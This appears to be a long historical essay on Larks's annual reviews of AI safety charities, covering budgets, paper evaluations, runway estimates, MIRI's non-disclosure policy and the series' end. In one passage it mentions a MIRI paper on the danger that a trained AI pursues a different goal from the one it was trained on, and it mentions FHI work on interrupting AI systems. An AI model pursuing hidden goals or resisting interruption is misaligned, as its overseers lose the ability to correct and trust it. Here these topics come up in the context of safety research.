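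The proof was less complete than it looked. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) credited the 2016 paper with the first solution, but wrote that it had not fully and correctly stated or proved an answer to the original problem, in which players already know the game. They then supplied one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so this was partly a correction of their own work. A donor without specialist training could hardly have spotted the gap.

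### The organisations and their budgets

MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016, slightly more than the year before. Larks was less enthusiastic about some of MIRI's other work, such as a model of human values that seemed unlikely to lead to the right answer. Larks also objected that MIRI had paid Yudkowsky, its lead researcher, to write for a startup that he partly owned.

FHI spent £1.1 million, or about $1.4 million. Besides the work on interruptions, Larks admired its research on how an AI could learn the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent. But the method could not separate values from biases. Someone who keeps smoking may enjoy it or may be trying and failing to stop, and the behaviour fits both explanations. Larks thought Bostrom's paper on the costs and benefits of open AI research was valuable, but feared that the people setting up open AI projects would ignore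 it. FHI's joint work with the Global Priorities Project was sound economics that seemed unlikely to make much difference to AI risk. Larks suspected that if the project's donors all switched to FHI, the project's researchers might end up working there.

GCRI operated on about $170,000. In a paper on promoting safe AI, Baum argued that talk of an "AI arms race" discourages a culture of safety, and suggested that the military and the car industry might be allies. Another GCRI paper broke down the routes to an AI catastrophe into a tree of events, as engineers do for accidents. Larks thought people in industry were unlikely to have written either paper.

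Larks saw less reason to donate to the remaining groups. CHAI had over $5 million and good prospects, but every publication on its website seemed to be older than the centre. Larks valued FLI more for building agreement among researchers than for its grants, which tended to go to shorter-term projects. Donors could support most of the good long-term projects directly through MIRI or FHI. AI Impacts had done interesting work on computing power but apparently did not need money.

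CSER had helped to win £10 million for a second research centre in Cambridge, but had no published research on its website. Larks wondered whether the new centre would have the same trouble hiring as CSER. A CSER staff member replied a year later. This person had been CSER's only employee until the first researcher arrived in autumn 2015, and had spent that time raising money and planning while working part-time in a post shared with FHI.

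### MIRI, FHI and the donation

Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the danger more directly. MIRI's plans might fail if researchers reached general AI simply by adding layers to neural networks. But Larks believed that nobody else would do MIRI's work, and that it would matter more than FHI's if MIRI was right about the problem.

MIRI's uniqueness is a weaker argument for it than it seems, because Larks also considered FHI "already pretty irreplaceable". Suppose FHI's work had a 60% chance of being useful and a 20% chance of appearing anyway, while MIRI's had a 30% chance of being useful and no chance of appearing anyway. Multiplying the chance that the work is useful by the chance that it wouldn't otherwise appear gives 0.48 for FHI (0.6 × 0.8) and 0.30 for MIRI (0.3 × 1). MIRI's work, if useful, would then have to be at least 1.6 times as valuable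 as FHI's to match it. With numbers like these, the case for MIRI depends mostly on how much its work would matter if it was right, and Larks says very little about that.

Larks decided to donate to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more for MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to GCRI. Larks hid this decision in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

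Larks did not calculate a cost per paper, but the essay's figures are enough to estimate one. If each organisation gets full credit for a top-five paper it wrote alone and half for a shared one, MIRI has 2.5 papers at $0.7 million each, and FHI has 0.5, at a rate of $2.8 million per paper. The comparison depends heavily on how credit for two papers is divided. With full credit for the work on interruptions, FHI's figure halves to $1.4 million. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* also counted the grain-of-truth paper as FHI's, since Leike had become a research associate there. Adding half credit for that paper lowers FHI's figure to about $0.93 million, a third more than MIRI's instead of four times as much. By Larks's own rules, though, FHI should not get this last half, because Leike was at the Australian National University when the paper came out.

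GCRI had none of the top five papers and still got a donation, so a ratio of this kind cannot have decided the donations. Its low budget of $170,000 probably helped. If all of that had gone on the two strategy papers that Larks praised, each would have cost $85,000.

The commenter who wanted GCRI to have a chance to grow also praised Baum and his colleague David Denkenberger for sharing their expertise and contacts with other groups. GCRI was less able than the larger organisations to attract major funders, so small donations mattered more to it. But the commenter admitted that the case for GCRI was weaker for AI safety alone than for global catastrophes in general.

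Another reader asked why Larks had split the money. A few thousand dollars hardly changes what a million-dollar organisation can do with the next dollar, so a small donor should normally give everything to the best option. The reader suggested that Larks might have been undecided and uncomfortable about leaving a good option out, or might have expected one organisation to run short of good uses for the money because so many readers would follow the advice. Larks gives no reason in the essay. The second explanation would be a good reason to split a published recommendation, but it applies less to Larks's own donation.

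### How the judgements fared

The choice of *Concrete Problems* held up well. Roughly 95 papers responded to it within a year, which is good evidence that it reached the researchers it was meant for. Larks was unsure how much credit *Concrete Problems* deserved for one of them, on safe exploration, because that paper largely extended earlier work. Larks also worried that making particular systems safer without addressing the larger dangers could speed up the arrival of unsafe AI. Researchers were still using the paper's list of problems years later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it commonly cited and compares three of the five problems with real cases to find difficulties that existing frameworks miss.

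*Logical Induction* helped MIRI win a $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Open Philanthropy explained the grant largely by a very positive review of the paper from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. MIRI reported in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. One critic complained that a grant more than seven times the size of the previous one deserved a fuller explanation. The review supports Larks's view that the paper was good mathematics, but a single anonymous opinion is weak evidence that the paper made AI safer. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2.65 million over two years.

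Larks's main worry about MIRI also proved justified. The leading AI systems of the next decade were large neural networks, and by 2024 MIRI had become pessimistic enough about technical solutions to make public communication its priority. FHI, whose work Larks had considered the safer choice, closed the same year.

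## How it became an annual series, and why it ended

In the 2016 essay, Larks offered to repeat the exercise if readers found it useful. When the second edition came out in December 2017, a commenter described the first as tied for the most upvoted post in the Forum's history. Larks published four more, one each December through 2021.

### The later editions

The basic procedure hardly changed, and in 2017 Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". But the field was growing quickly. Larks sent draft sections to four organisations in 2017, 12 in 2019 and at least 22 in 2021.

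| Edition | Main changes | Where Larks gave or planned to give |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FHI left out at its own request | MIRI and GCRI, with much less to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | More groups, a detailed review of CHAI, estimates of financial reserves | CHAI, GCRI, and individual researchers as a reward for good past work |
| 2019 | Topic tags, a section on funds that distribute other people's donations | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, the Long-Term Future Fund |
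| 2020 | Questions about staff who had joined or left | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund, probably BERI |
| 2021 | A question to each organisation about which other group it would fund | The Long-Term Future Fund |

The topic tags were short labels, such as "Forecasting", that let readers search a very long page for one kind of research. Ought was a small technical research group. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helped university groups do things that universities make difficult, such as hiring engineers and assistants.

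GCRI's growth was a small test of Larks's suspicion in 2016 that very small organisations become less efficient as they grow. GCRI took on a second full-time employee, and its spending rose from $140,000 in 2018 to $250,000 in 2019, but its output fell. GCRI attributed the fall partly to the timing of publications and partly to a decision to put quality before quantity. Larks gave it one more donation in case the timing was to blame, but did not include it among the recipients in 2020 or 2021. The result fits Larks's suspicion, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one year at one group.

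Meanwhile, more of the best research came from organisations that small donors could not usefully support. Larks's favourite paper of 2017 was probably one by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who trained an AI by asking people which of two clips of its behaviour they preferred. By 2021, Larks thought that companies were doing a growing share of the best work and that many good charities already had enough money.

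This helps explain why Larks turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and gives them to projects its managers choose. In 2017 Larks noted that the Fund had made one smallish grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money. Its only manager, Nick Beckstead, also worked at Open Philanthropy, which had far more to give. By 2019 four people ran the Fund and backed many small projects that an individual donor could not have found. They still gave more than a quarter of the money to major organisations, which Larks considered a mild tax on donors who could assess those organisations themselves.

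Larks pointed out that a donor who gives through a fund has to judge the fund instead of the individual organisations. Larks judged the Long-Term Future Fund mainly by going through its grants, and estimated that 85% of the money it gave out in 2021 went to things Larks would have funded too. When Larks asked organisations whom they would fund other than themselves, the Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin, followed by a vague suggestion to fund whatever seemed short of money. These answers are useful evidence because researchers know things about each other's work that outsiders do not. But researchers are also likely to name groups that everyone has heard of, and some may have hoped for a grant from the Fund. Larks thought this second bias was small, because each of them could expect only a small share of any extra money.

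### Runway

From 2018 Larks also estimated each organisation's runway, which is how long its reserves would last. The formula in the 2021 edition was:

runway in years = cash and pledged funding ÷ next year's budget

BERI had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2.0 million in 2022, so its runway was 2.4 ÷ 2.0 = 1.2 years. In 2018 Larks had first subtracted from the budget any annual funding that donors had already committed. If donors had committed $0.5 million of BERI's budget, the 2018 formula would have given 2.4 ÷ (2.0 − 0.5) = 1.6 years.

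Larks used runway as a rough measure of urgency, and thought charities tended to want too much. Money in the bank could be paying for research now, at that charity or another, and an organisation with large reserves has less need to convince donors that its work is worthwhile. In 2018 Larks considered a year's reserves enough, and from 2019 allowed about 18 months. Larks accepted that charities have some reason for caution, since they may be expensive to close and restart, and donors can be fickle.

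In 2018 Larks described what might happen if charities and donors kept disagreeing about reserves. A cautious charity cuts its work to make its money last longer. Donors then give less, because a smaller charity needs smaller reserves, and the charity cuts its work again. Eventually it has no budget, and the money has gone to groups that spend it faster. Larks approved of this outcome because it turns donations into research sooner. But that is only an advantage if the research is equally good, and a cautious charity could lose its funding to a worse one that spends faster.

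The ratio also depends on how much an organisation plans to spend. AI Safety Support, which coached people starting out in the field, had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000 in 2022, which gave it a runway of 0.7 years. It had spent only $170,000 in 2021, and at that rate its money would have lasted more than two and a half years. A short runway can mean that a group is about to close or that it hopes to expand, and a donor should respond differently to each. Larks called the calculation "very naïve" and said the results were only suggestive.

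### The secrecy problem

Larks could judge organisations only on what they were willing to share. In 2017 FHI asked to be left out. Larks agreed with regret, because FHI had published an impressive list of papers and would have been a strong candidate for a donation. FHI returned in later editions, but in 2021 it could not share its financial information, so Larks could only guess at its budget. Oxford University had also temporarily banned it from raising funds, for reasons Larks did not know.

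When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its research forum, including a series that posed and then solved a problem about how agents can form stable models of each other. Larks decided not to credit the posts until MIRI wrote them up as papers, because outsiders could hardly assess them otherwise. Larks conceded that anyone who counted them would think MIRI much more productive, and might conclude that its research was speeding up.

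In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually a benefit to safety. It had published almost nothing that year.

Larks found this "very awkward to deal with". Some safety research could also help people build dangerous AI sooner. If donors fund only published work, researchers have a reason to publish such results anyway or to avoid the subject. Larks did not know of anyone clearly better suited than MIRI to do secret research, if such research is necessary.

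But outsiders cannot tell an organisation with dangerous discoveries from one with no discoveries. MIRI's researchers might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or might be hiding misconduct. Larks assumed that such intelligent people at least thought their work was important, but noted that talented teams have often spent years in isolation on pointless projects. If donors accept secrecy as an excuse, charlatans will use it too. Secrecy also makes the field look unproductive to people who might join it and cuts researchers off from criticism. In 2019 two academic philosophers published critiques of MIRI's work on decision theory. Larks thought their criticisms were largely mistaken, but that the philosophers had shown that MIRI's researchers did not properly understand the academic work they were arguing against.

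Larks considered several ways round the problem. Donors could rely on the researchers' honesty, but Larks did not think people at MIRI, or at many other organisations, were scrupulous enough for that. Employees might report wrongdoing without leaking dangerous results. A major donor could read the private work and vouch for it, but MIRI had not told Larks of any such arrangement.

In 2018 Larks stopped donating to MIRI after many years of support, citing its lack of disclosure and its large budget and reserves. A year later Larks praised a paper led by MIRI's Evan Hubinger as excellent. The paper was about the danger that a trained AI system might pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. Larks still gave MIRI nothing, and explained in 2020 that a few strong publications were not enough to justify funding a large organisation year after year.

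Larks was less strict with the Long-Term Future Fund. In December 2021 the total on its website was about eight months out of date and omitted 55 grants worth about $3.5 million. The fund had also started to let people apply anonymously. Larks criticised it for both but donated anyway, because its managers had privately shared enough information. Larks had suggested that a trusted insider could vouch for MIRI's secret work, and now played a similar role for the fund. A list of grants is easier to check than secret mathematics, but most readers had not seen the private information and had to take Larks's word.

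### The end of the series

By then Larks was also asking readers to accept undisclosed conflicts of interest. In 2016 Larks had criticised the personal ties between Open Philanthropy's staff and the people they were assessing. In 2019 Larks's own conflicts prevented Larks from evaluating Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor was Jaan Tallinn. By 2021 Larks had so many that readers were asked to assume a conflict with every organisation in the review, because another ethical obligation prevented Larks from listing them all. This was honest, but it didn't help readers correct the comparison between groups, as they could have done by discounting praise for a group where they knew Larks had a friend. Larks told readers not to treat the 2021 decision as a recommendation.

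The work had also become too much for one person with a job. Larks was spending more time collecting scattered facts and less time on analysis, and advertised for a research assistant for the following year.

On 30 August 2022, Larks announced in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022) that there would be no seventh edition and that someone else was welcome to take over. The reasons included lack of time and conflicts of interest. Larks had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the effective altruism community, and no longer needed them for that.

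Larks's other reason was that small donors now had little left to decide. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money, and so did FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose profits had begun to fund AI safety work. If these funders supported a large organisation, a small donation would mostly replace money they would have given it anyway. If they had rejected one, a small donor who disagreed with them was probably wrong. If they had never heard of a small organisation, Larks probably could not help either.

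This argument has some gaps. Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its support to about half of a charity's budget. Under that limit, another $100,000 from outsiders could allow Open Philanthropy to give $100,000 more, so the donation would attract money instead of replacing it. Larks disliked the policy but had noticed in 2017 that it could work this way for MIRI. A big funder's rejection is also weaker evidence if nobody is free to dispute it, and Larks wrote in the 2021 edition that virtually everyone able to evaluate the field independently had taken Open Philanthropy's money or might want to. Large funders can also disappear, as FTX did when it went bankrupt in November 2022, about ten weeks after the announcement.

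Two people who replied to Larks thought the reviews could still be valuable. Nuño Sempere expected the main benefit to come from changing large funders' minds. Ozzie Gooen thought the total benefit might be higher than ever because there were more decisions to inform, though Larks's time was probably worth more too. The sums involved support their view. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $68.5 million on AI in the year before the 2021 edition. Redirecting 1% of that would have moved $685,000, far more than a typical small donor could give. But Open Philanthropy may not have learned much from Larks, who mostly read public papers in the evenings, because it had a large professional staff who could question applicants directly.

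### Readers and critics

The reviews reached readers outside the Forum. Giving Compass, a website for donors, reprinted part of the 2017 conclusion. In *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander listed that year's edition alongside the recommendations of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Larks had encrypted the conclusion to make people think for themselves first, but Alexander told readers who only wanted the answer to skip to it and decode it. For anyone too lazy to do that, he linked to the donation page of the "top recommended charity", although Larks had named four recipients without ranking them.

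Rohin Shah, whose *Alignment Newsletter* summarised new research, wrote that he looked forward to the review every year and that anyone donating in the field should read it. The review also reminded him how much work his newsletter missed. Shah had worked at CHAI, one of Larks's favourite organisations, but his point about coverage did not depend on Larks's opinion of CHAI.

Alex Flint, who had helped review drafts of the first two editions, responded to a later one in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He admired Larks for drawing conclusions about where to give, which he thought was much harder than summarising papers. But those conclusions depended on knowing which research had depth, meaning that it improved our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. Flint did not know how to judge this quickly, and found it extremely hard to say even which papers from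 2012 or 2018 had made a difference.

Flint also criticized the "research flywheel", which Larks had added in 2018 as an account of how the field might succeed. Interesting problems attract new researchers, and when they solve some of them, the field gains prestige and attracts more people, who find further problems. Flint called this "completely wrong". He thought growth usually makes deep work harder, as it does in a company with too many employees, because most people cannot ignore the noise around them. He also thought prestige would attract people who did not care about the goal and distract those who did.

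A commenter replied to Flint that a research field is less like a company than he supposed, because researchers can choose not to read each other's papers. Someone at MIRI had told her that he mostly didn't read them. She thought the constant pressure to publish was the main obstacle to deep work in universities. If she was right, a yearly comparison that gives credit for papers adds to the problem, much as Anna Salamon had argued in 2016.

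Larks later had doubts about the series too. In a Forum discussion about the lack of independent evaluators, Larks described the reviews as a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" that had helped an unknown number of people. They got many votes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors told Larks, occasionally years later, that they had benefited, but they rarely said how much. The highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, although Larks didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result. Another participant in the discussion offered to pay for the old reviews retrospectively or to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023.

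### Later guides

Someone else in that discussion suggested that the field had no equivalent of GiveWell because a few funders provided most of the money, people who could do the job well preferred to work for Open Philanthropy or do research themselves, and the field's friendliness discouraged candid criticism.

Later guides have done some of what Larks's reviews did. In 2023 Gavin and others published the first of a series of shallow reviews of alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend. They arranged it by line of research instead of by organisation. For each line they tried to list how it was meant to help, the people involved, the main criticisms, the funders and a rough estimate of the staff and money. Directing donations was not their main aim, "unlike the late Larks reviews", and they suggested that donors give to funds run by specialists. They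 also warned that nobody, themselves included, had read everything on the list. Donors could use the review to learn what an approach was and who disagreed with it, but they would still have to decide which approaches most deserved money.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, came closer to what Larks had done. He drew on his work as one of several recommenders who assess applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Although he worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025, he could not seriously investigate every promising group and had to rely on rules of thumb. He advised donors to do their own research if they were giving a lot by their own standards, and to do only as much checking as was worth their time if they were giving little.

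*GiveWell for AI Safety: Lessons Learned in a Week* describes a much shorter attempt at a comparison. It found that four groups working on the risks from superintelligence (Redwood Research, CHAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center) accepted donations online but were not publicly asking for them. The same situation had discouraged Larks, because many of the obvious research groups do not seem to need a small donor's money.

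Other writers have responded by considering donations outside research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) briefly reviewed organisations for a second year and explained his own giving, concentrating on policy and advocacy. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* argues that political campaigning is seriously short of money while research charities are not, and that donors should switch even if they lose a tax deduction. Larks had considered campaigns aimed at the general public probably harmful, and a donor who still believes that has no reason to switch, even if the campaigners need money.
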